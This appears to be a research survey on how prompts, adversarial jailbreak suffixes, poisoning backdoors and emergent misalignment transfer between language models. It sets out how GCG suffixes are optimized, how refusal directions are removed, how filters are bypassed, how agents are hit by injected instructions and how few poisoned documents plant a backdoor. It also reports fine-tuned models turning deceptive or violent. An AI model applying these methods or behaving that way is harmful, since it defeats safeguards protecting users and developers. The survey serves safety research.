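### Which parts of a prompt transfer

In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) separately optimized two parts of a prompt for sorting the messages in a busy chat room into the conversations they belong to. The two parts were the task instructions and the format of the chat. A short program produced the format, for example by grouping messages by conversation and listing the participants. The researchers optimized both parts on Qwen3.5-9B, in four versions of the task, and then tried the results on Gemma-4-12B.

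The optimized formats improved the average score of Qwen, the source model, in all four versions, but on Gemma they did worse than the starting prompt in most versions. The optimized instructions did not always help Qwen, but they transferred better. On Gemma, they beat the starting prompt in three versions, and in the fourth the search had found nothing better than the starting instructions.

With Qwen, the best format also scored highest on two other chat collections, one of them from a different platform, so the formats were not simply overfitted to one set of chats. However, the best format did not transfer reliably to a new model. Each result comes from a single optimization run. The format that did best on Qwen also contained a little task advice, despite the rule against it, so the experiment did not completely separate instructions from format.

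Shortening a prompt can also make it specific to one model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a 1,749-character prompt whose worked example showed how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their software deleted pieces of the prompt, keeping each deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas, and removed 65% of the text on average. They did this with six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, then gave each shortened prompt to the other five.

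With randomness switched off, 22 of the 30 pairs produced output in a usable form, and their average accuracy was 78.1%. The average is about 57% if the eight failures count as zero. At a moderate randomness setting, with prompts shortened at that setting, 28 pairs did so, and the average was about 70% with failures counted as zero.

The most drastic cuts tended to transfer worst, because the procedure deletes whatever the source model can do without, and another model may need it. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens of the original prompt, and those tokens averaged less than 50% on other models with randomness off. A prompt of about 63 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model failed on all five others. At the moderate setting, the same model's prompt kept about 97 tokens and averaged 93.4% on the others. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, since a 90-token prompt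 from Gemma did better than a 153-token one from Mistral. The study covers only one task, with two test requests.

### Searching with a cheap model

If prompts transfer from weak models to strong ones, a developer can save money by optimizing them on a weak model. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, tested whether they do, using 11 models and four tasks: answering questions that require several documents, following detailed instructions, competition mathematics, and checking claims.

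The saving comes from the number of calls. Suppose the optimizer model proposes A revisions. The source model tries each one on b training questions, as well as running the old prompt on them for comparison. K of the revisions pass this check and go on to the full set of N validation questions. The search then needs about

K × N + 2 × A × b

calls to the source model, and only A calls to the optimizer model. With A = 80, b = 3, K = 20 and N = 300, that is 6,480 calls to the source and 80 to the optimizer. Oved and colleagues therefore used the cheapest model available as the source and kept a strong model as the optimizer.

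Prompts optimized on a cheaper model and then transferred to the target did as well as or better than prompts optimized directly on the target in 36 of 48 comparisons. Optimizing on the cheaper model cost 5.6 to 14 times less for Claude and GPT targets, and 25 to 54 times less for Gemini targets. Several of these transfers crossed model families. For instance, prompts developed with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano worked on Claude models.

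When Oved and colleagues optimized prompts directly on a target, the target also wrote the revisions. The cheap search used a strong model to write them, so it had the better writer when the target was mid-priced. In a follow-up experiment that varied the writer and the scorer separately, they found that the improvement came from the writer. The results therefore don't mean that weak models are better sources in general, but the 36 comparisons do show that a weak model's scores are usually good enough for choosing among prompts that a strong model has written.

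Searching with a weak model also tended to produce more explicit prompts. They were longer than the directly optimized ones in 40 of 52 comparisons, typically by 29%, and contained more commands and prohibitions. Oved and colleagues suggest that a weak model scores well only when the prompt gives explicit instructions, and that a stronger model can use the same detail. This fits the results on shortened prompts, where text that the source model did not need was often useful to other models.

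### Why the results disagree

The starting prompt probably explains part of the disagreement. The chess study started with a single-sentence prompt, which left plenty of general advice to add, and most models could use some of it. If the starting prompt already explains the task well, more of any further gain has to come from correcting the source model's particular errors. None of these studies varied the starting prompt while keeping the task and models fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

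The target model also needs room to improve. On the sarcasm task, Llama and GPT-4.1 already scored above 92% with the original instructions, and DeepSeek's prompt changed neither score. But a low score does not guarantee that optimization will help. GPT-5.6 Luna solved about 32% of the chess puzzles, yet no optimizer raised its average, and adding worked examples lowered it to 23%. Oved and colleagues also warn that searching for prompts on the source model fails when that model can barely do the task, presumably because nearly every prompt then gets the same low score.

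Finally, the studies use different baselines. Lesort and colleagues and Chlenski and colleagues test whether a borrowed prompt beats the target model's starting prompt, while Oved and colleagues test whether it matches a prompt optimized for the target. On a task where optimization improves no model's performance, a borrowed prompt would fail the first test but pass the second.

### Adapting a prompt to a new model

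The most direct way to adapt a prompt is to run the search again on the new model. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's prompts raised GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 5.9 points, less than a third of the 19.5 points gained from a new search. The new search started from the original instructions. Starting from DeepSeek's prompts might have been faster, or it might have kept advice that did not suit GPT-4.1.

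A full search is not always worth running. On chess, the best direct search on DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on average than Jev's prompt. A developer who already has prompts from several models can test each one on the new model. With seven prompts and 300 validation questions, this takes 2,100 calls, about a third of the number in the example above. Takada and colleagues' results also suggest a partial search that keeps the task instructions and optimizes only the format for the new model.

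Another approach is to learn a general way to rewrite one model's prompts for another, much as the maps in the previous section convert steering vectors. Such a method could learn from tasks that have good prompts for both models, then apply the differences between those prompts to a new one. It would have to do better than leaving the prompt unchanged, which was already as good as a direct search in most of Oved and colleagues' comparisons.

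## Adversarial suffixes that break refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers add adversarial suffixes to those requests to get an answer anyway. An optimized prompt usually contains advice that another model can follow, but most of these suffixes are gibberish, so they transfer only if the target model happens to react to the string as the source model did. The first results suggested that suffixes often transferred, even to commercial chatbots, but later tests found much less transfer.

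### What the search minimizes

The standard search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a compliant phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a phishing email". The search targets only the opening, but a model chooses each token based on the preceding text, so it usually goes on to comply.

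For a request x, a suffix s and a compliant opening y, the loss on source model m is −log pₘ(y | x + s), where pₘ is the probability the model gives to the whole opening. An opening with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, and one with a probability of a half has a loss of 0.7. A suffix optimized for one request and one model may work only there, so GCG can average the loss over R requests and M source models:

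L(s) = (1/RM) Σᵣ Σₘ −log pₘ(yᵣ | xᵣ + s)

Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot change them gradually. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss most and shortlists those. It then computes the true loss for a sample of the shortlist and keeps the replacement with the lowest loss. Computing the gradient requires access to the source model's weights, so attackers use open models.

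This objective does not include the target model. A target with a different tokenizer will not receive the tokens that the search chose, because it splits the same string differently. The general argument about inputs and activations allows for text attacks to transfer, but it does not establish that any given suffix will.

### The transfer first reported

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They optimized each suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 388 others. The table gives the attack success rates on the proprietary models of the time.

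| Target | Plain request | Best of the three suffixes | At least one suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets four attempts at each request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with a longer string that joins them. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied. Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The middle column is a better guide to what one string can do, and it still shows gains of 26 to 46 points on four of the five models, all except Claude 2.

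The researchers showed preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so any later test on those companies' models may involve a system the developer had already patched.

### Replications on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same source models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each set of source models and reported the average gain over the same request without a suffix. Some suffixes transferred to the open chat models Guanaco and MPT. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling, even though they tested the suffixes on the requests used to make them, which should have been easier than new requests.

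The source models were the same as before, so they do not explain the difference. The new targets explain part of it, because Meade and colleagues included models whose developers had used preference training for safety, and those resisted best. Meade and colleagues also used a more varied subset of the original requests, which are repetitive (25 contain the word "bomb"). The earlier judge counted any answer without stock refusal phrases as a success, even if it was evasive or meaningless. Meade and colleagues replaced it with Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. They also averaged results over suffixes, whereas the earlier study often reported the result for the best one.

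With the old judge, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They did not find the original measurements to be wrong, but the broader claim that a suffix made this way would work on most models failed.

Using preference-trained models as sources did not help. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and those made on 13B failed on 7B. But the suffixes made on 13B raised the attack success rate on 13B itself by only four points on average, so there was almost no effect to transfer. These failures reflect a weak source attack as much as a difference between models.

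Meade and colleagues provide the best evidence that later training matters. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, the preference-trained version. The new model refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as the chat model, but GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, while the chat model resisted far longer. Both models came from the same base, so the base cannot account for the difference. Fine-tuning on the chat model's answers copied its refusals but little of its resistance to suffixes.

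*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates with a similar gap. Transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 37 to 48% of requests to early Qwen chat models, which had only supervised safety training, compared with 7 to 10% without a suffix. On the preference-trained Llama 2 models, they succeeded on 13 to 17%, compared with less than 1% without a suffix. The Llama 2 models also had a system prompt with safety guidelines, so training was not the only difference.

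The source models matter as well. *SALSA* (2026) reports that one method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models had supplied its suffixes.

### The refusal direction

Researchers try to explain why some suffixes transfer by examining how the suffixes change a model's activations, especially along the refusal direction r. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and it is the kind of direction that Armstrong and colleagues moved between models. Arditi and colleagues computed it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at each layer and token position, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

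Arditi and colleagues then tested the direction r in two ways. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. To remove it, they replaced every activation x with x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This subtracts the part of x that lies along r. The models then answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Because these are interventions, they show that the direction affects refusal, not just accompanies it. They also found that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction inside the model.

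Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because a task is beyond the model, and found that they point different ways. But adding any of them to the activations had much the same effect on how often a model refused. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. According to that work, a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

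### Features of suffixes that transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used the refusal direction to predict which suffixes would work. On each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of this work concerns transfer between requests within a single model.

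They measured four features. Here, a(p) is the activation at the end of request p, and a(p + s) is the activation when suffix s follows it.

- Semantic similarity is how close the new request is in meaning to the one used to make the suffix.
- Refusal connectivity is a(p) · r, or how strongly the request points toward refusal before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is a(p) · r − a(p + s) · r, or how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
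- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a(p + s) − a(p) at right angles to r.

Suppose r = (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). Then the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3, and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds of success. The table gives the coefficients when the last three features are analyzed together. Raising a feature with coefficient b by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by eᵇ, with the other features held at their averages.

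| Feature | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push has the largest effect in every model except Vicuna. If a suffix had a 1% chance of success, one standard deviation more push would raise that chance to about 3% in Llama 3.2 and 27% in Llama 2. Orthogonal shift was positively associated with success in all four models when analyzed alone. The sign of its effect varies in the table, probably because suffixes that change the activations a lot tend to change them both along r and orthogonally to it. Semantic similarity, which Ball and colleagues analyzed separately, explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

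It is not very surprising that suffix push is a strong predictor, because the researchers measured it on the same pairs of request and suffix whose success they were predicting. If the refusal direction controls refusal, a suffix that moves the activations away from that direction should work almost by definition. The result supports this explanation of how suffixes succeed, but an attacker without access to the target's activations could not compute suffix push in advance.

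The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited because it comes from only one pair of models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficients resemble those within Qwen. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 had too few successes to show any significant effect.

Ball and colleagues also ran two interventions. In the first, they had a model reword each request ten times. Rewordings that pointed more toward refusal were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, which is at most about 3% of the variation. In the second, they changed GCG's objective to reward suffix push. On Llama 3.2, with 20 requests, success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% of pairings at the best of six settings, and fell below the starting rate at the strongest settings.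 Rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised success from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 to 53 of 2,000 pairings. They picked the best setting from the same results they report, so the true gains may be smaller. Because both experiments took place within single models, they give modest causal support to the account of how suffixes work, but none to the claim that these features govern transfer between models.

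### Similarity between the models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreaks. They made the jailbreaks by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Most of the strategies, such as role-play, translation into less common languages and encoded text, were not suffixes.

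The similarity score compares both models' activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt has a list of its 100 nearest neighbors in each model. The score is the number of neighbor pairs that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in either. If half of every list is the same in both models, they share 50 of 150 distinct neighbors per prompt, and the score is 0.33. Rotating one model's activations does not change the score.

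Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength as the average harmfulness score of ten answers from the source model. This strength always predicted success on the target model well when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This result concerns how well transfer can be predicted, not how much transfer occurs. If only 20 jailbreaks worked on a target, and they were the 20 strongest on the source, the prediction would be perfect even though nearly all the jailbreaks had failed. The result is also a correlation, and similar models tend to share a developer, training data and safety methods, any of which could give them the same weaknesses.

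Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the source's safety training intact, they mixed in its own refusals. The largest change was between a Qwen and a Gemma model, whose similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target. GCG suffixes made on the retrained source also transferred better than those made on the original.

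This result shows that training a source model on a target's harmless answers can increase transfer across families. It does not show that the rise in similarity caused the increase, because the training also changed many other things about the source. A useful control would be to train the same source on an unrelated model's answers. The result is consistent with early GCG results, in which suffixes optimized on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, worked best on GPT-3.5.

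Descent from a common model also matters, but it does not guarantee transfer, because fine-tuning can preserve a weakness or remove it. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of it. On a version left out of their training, the classifiers were right at least about 75% of the time. However, *Snare* (2026), a study of a defense against suffixes, found that suffixes that worked on a model failed completely on versions of it with low-rank adapters.

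### Newer proprietary models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) makes an unusually fair comparison between plain requests and requests with GCG suffixes, because it gives both the same number of attempts. Zou and colleagues had published two of the five suffixes, one was made on Vicuna 7B, and two were made on Llama 2 7B. Luo and Han tried each of 100 harmful requests 15 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

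| Target | Plain request | GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

The gain is 43 points on GPT-3.5, 8 on GPT-4o, and zero on Claude Sonnet 4. Success also depends on the number of attempts. On GPT-3.5, plain requests succeeded 46% of the time with five attempts and 67% with 80.

One attack that used a suffix did better on Claude Sonnet 4, with a success rate of 44%. It combined the suffix with a handwritten template, and Luo and Han did not test the two separately, so the template may explain most of its success. A readable attack that hid the request inside a longer fictional task succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, although it had 36 attempts. The weak results for gibberish therefore do not mean that the models were secure.

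Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested a related attack on later models. They used GCG to surround a malicious instruction with gibberish, then placed it in material that an AI agent would read while doing a job, such as an email. This tests whether the agent follows the injected instruction, not whether it refuses a user's harmful request. The strings succeeded 48 to 61% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the source model, and 22 to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen3 models. The success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

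The attack clearly works much less often outside the Qwen family, but it is unclear how much of its success within the family comes from the gibberish. On the source model, the instruction alone worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four test settings and a fifth of the time in another, so it may also explain part of the success on other Qwen models. GPT-5 was still vulnerable to readable attacks. When Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write such attacks and revise them against an agent running on GPT-5, 4.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the tasks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, only 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

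There is less evidence for 2026 models. Luo and Han left the strongest proprietary models out of their main comparison because nearly every attack failed on them in pilot runs. They included two small 2026 models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only to test defenses, and they do not report how well suffixes worked on those models without a defense. Most likely, a gibberish suffix made on an open model rarely works on a current flagship system, but it is harder to tell whether the model itself or something around it stops the attack.

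### The model and the deployed product

A commercial chatbot is more than a model. The provider may add a system prompt, an input filter that blocks suspicious requests and an output filter that blocks harmful answers. An attack on the product has to get past all of them:

product success rate = q × m × o

An attack's success rate against a product with input and output filters is q × m × o, where q is the share of attacks that pass the input filter, m is the share of those that the model answers, and o is the share of those answers that pass the output filter. If q is 20%, m is 15% and o is 30%, the success rate is 0.9%. A test with 100 requests would probably find one success or none, even though the suffix had transferred to the model.

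*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 0% for transferred GCG suffixes on GPT-5. But under the paper's own attack, GPT-5 often began a harmful answer before an external filter stopped it. The 0% therefore measures the model and filter together, and the suffixes' success rate against the model alone could be higher.

System prompts can also greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests, though the effect depends on the model. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B, it complied with 23% of harmful requests under its default system prompt and 80% without it. After the same intervention, Qwen 7B complied with 79% under its default system prompt and 75% without it.

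Luo and Han measured how much input and output filters reduced the success rate of five kinds of attack, two of which used suffixes, on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The best single input filter cut the success rate by 80% on average, and the best single output filter cut it by 71%. Two input filters and two output filters together cut it by 95%. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same four filters cut it by 92% and 96%. The four filters also blocked 7 to 8% of a set of harmless requests chosen to sound harmful.

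One simple filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which usually includes gibberish. It cut success by only 19% on average across suffixes and three other attacks. Those three used readable text, which such a filter would tend to let through, so the average is a poor measure of how well it stops suffixes.

An outsider can rarely measure q, m and o separately on a proprietary system. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results for this reason, and because OpenAI might have patched the models. Luo and Han add that a provider may tighten the filters for an account that keeps sending harmful requests, so the product can change during an experiment. They suggest using providers' own testing programs, where researchers could control the safety settings. Running the same suffixes with the filters on and off would show how much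 the filters reduce the measured transfer.

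## Poisoned data with visible content and ordinary imitation

An adversarial suffix works only on a model that already reacts to it as the attacker wants, but training data can create the reaction. If the examples openly show a request and the unwanted response, any model trained on them may pick up the behavior, regardless of who wrote them. Developers rely on the same effect when they train a small model on a large model's answers.

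### How a trigger becomes a backdoor

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker plants one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. The rest of the data shows normal responses to inputs without the trigger.

A toy model shows how training separates the two cases. Let p be the probability of the unwanted response, and suppose that

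log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt,

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Normal examples push a down, and poisoned examples push a + b up. Training can do both at once by making a very negative and b large. With a = −4.6 and b = 9.2, the unwanted response has a probability of 1% without the trigger and 99% with it.

In a real network, many weights together do what b does, and they differ from model to model. The attacker does not need to know them, because training finds suitable weights in each model. The training loss depends on the example's text and the model being trained, regardless of who wrote the text. A different tokenizer can ruin an optimized suffix, but it only splits a poisoned example into different tokens, and the content to be learned stays the same.

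### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor using gibberish that no language model had written. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

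They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

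They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage, the largest model would require over 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

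The pattern also held for other behaviors. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter research model, with examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and they got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But Draganov and colleagues found that the success of another poison, Phantom Transfer, depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the count.

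The 72 pretrained models differ in size and amount of training text but all belong to one family, so they show only that a larger model of the same design is no safer. The results on Pythia, Llama and GPT-3.5 show that backdoors also work in other families, but not whether one family needs more poisoned data than another, because the experiments differed. The Pythia test used a different behavior and stage of training, and OpenAI ran the GPT-3.5 training on its own systems, perhaps with a different procedure from the one used for Llama.

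Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives a developer's later training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Later training differs between developers, so the same poisoned web pages could leave a lasting backdoor in one company's product but not in another's.

### The same poison in several families

A direct comparison requires training models from different developers on the same poison. Such a test has no source model, so the retained share does not apply, and the trained models are compared with each other instead. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models from five families on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack needs no trigger phrase because the task itself triggers it. When asked to write a poem from a title, the model is meant to include a year,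 animal, place or name that the attacker has chosen. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned poems, and none of the 12 models is a GPT model.

The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. The table gives the success rates, with a range for each family that has more than one model.

| Family | Models | Average over 16 versions | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 and 3 | 6 | 30–52% | 74–92% |
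| Llama 3 | 2 | 42–44% | 82–86% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 36–38% | 71–73% |
| Yi 1.5 | 1 | 33% | 78% |
| Mistral | 1 | 26% | 57% |

The averages of the six Qwen models span 22 points, almost as much as the 26 points across all 12 models. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. The design of the poison matters more. Poems that mentioned the chosen word five times worked about twice as well as poems that mentioned it once, and success fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs. These are raw rates, and an unpoisoned model might sometimes put an animal or a year in a poem anyway.

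Success rates for backdoors with a trigger also vary little between models. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports rates of 95% for GPT-2, 89% for both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 86% for TinyLlama. It attributes the differences to architecture, but these models also differ in size and pretraining data.

Models differ much more when the data describes a behavior without demonstrating it. Zühlke, Kudenko and Nejdl (2026), in *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, mixed 200 short descriptions of a fictional assistant into 49,800 ordinary instructions. One assistant, Aardvark, answers the name of a country with its calling code, and another, Raccoon, answers an adjective with its opposite. The researchers trained a separate model for each assistant, then prompted it using that assistant's name. Llama 3 8B gave the calling code 93% of the time and Mistral 7B 69%. But Llama gave the opposite of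 an adjective only 1% of the time, while Mistral did so 92% of the time. Falcon 7B learned none of the eight behaviors tested.

Some of the low scores may be due to how the models were tested rather than a failure to learn. In one variant, Zühlke and colleagues replaced a letter of Raccoon's name with an Ethiopian character. Mistral then gave opposites 100% of the time when the prompt had the same format as the descriptions, but only 4% of the time in the usual chat format.

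### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behavior on tasks unlike the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a case they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

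In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained two GPT and two Qwen models on the same insecure code. As a control, they trained fresh copies on secure code. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before training | Secure code | Insecure code | Difference between secure and insecure |
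|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

All four models became less aligned, but GPT-4o's result is closer to either Qwen model's than to GPT-4.1's. Qwen3 also dropped 11 points after training on secure code, the control, which is about a third of its drop after insecure code.

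For Llama and Gemma, the broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on the same 13 datasets, including insecure code and several kinds of bad advice, and tested them for eight behaviors, such as deception and discrimination. For each behavior they computed

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

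For example, if deception rises from 20% to 60% of answers, the shift is 0.5, because it rose by 40 of the possible 80 percentage points. The table gives each model's average over the behaviors and datasets.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.197 |
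| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 0.001 |

The Qwen and Gemma models' scores overlap, and the newest model in each family shifted least. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so a different random seed could change the order of models with similar scores.

A trigger can also confine emergent misalignment. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model only on bad medical advice, always with the same trigger, an instruction to answer between two tags. The data had no normal examples, so nothing in it limited the bad behavior to the trigger. In the toy model above, training would raise a and b equally. Starting from a = −4.6 and b = 0, each would rise by about 4.6, bringing a to zero and the unwanted response to 50% even without the trigger.

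Saxena found far less leakage than that, although the test used unrelated questions rather than medical ones. Without the trigger, the models gave misaligned answers 0 to 1% of the time. With it, the rates were 22.8% for Qwen, 13.0% for Llama and 12.2% for Gemma. The ranking depended on the topic of the training data. When the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, Gemma had the highest rate with the trigger (26%) and Llama the lowest (9%). Saxena trained Gemma for three passes through the data and the other models for one, so the rates do not show which family is most susceptible.

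### Why the rates differ

Model size explains some of the variation in misalignment after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, did so with one seed. Size and misalignment correlated at 0.67 across these 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the two models that became more misaligned with both seeds.

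The amount of training also matters. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. With a much lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, GPT-4o kept almost all of the skill, but its misalignment fell by about three quarters. Two models trained for the same number of steps may therefore be at different points in this process, so some apparent differences between families could come from how strongly the training affected each model.

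The way researchers attach low-rank adapters can have a similar effect. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this explains Qwen3.8's near-zero shift. Most of its layers do not use the standard attention mechanism, so the adapters could change attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral had the highest score, but some of its worse answers may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary ability tests fell by 6.7 points.

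Insecure code is also a fairly weak dataset for causing misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice on topics such as health, law and car maintenance misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, but only seven also became less truthful on a general test. Their alignment test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to medical advice. The effect was thus more consistent across models for behavior close to the training examples than for behavior further away.

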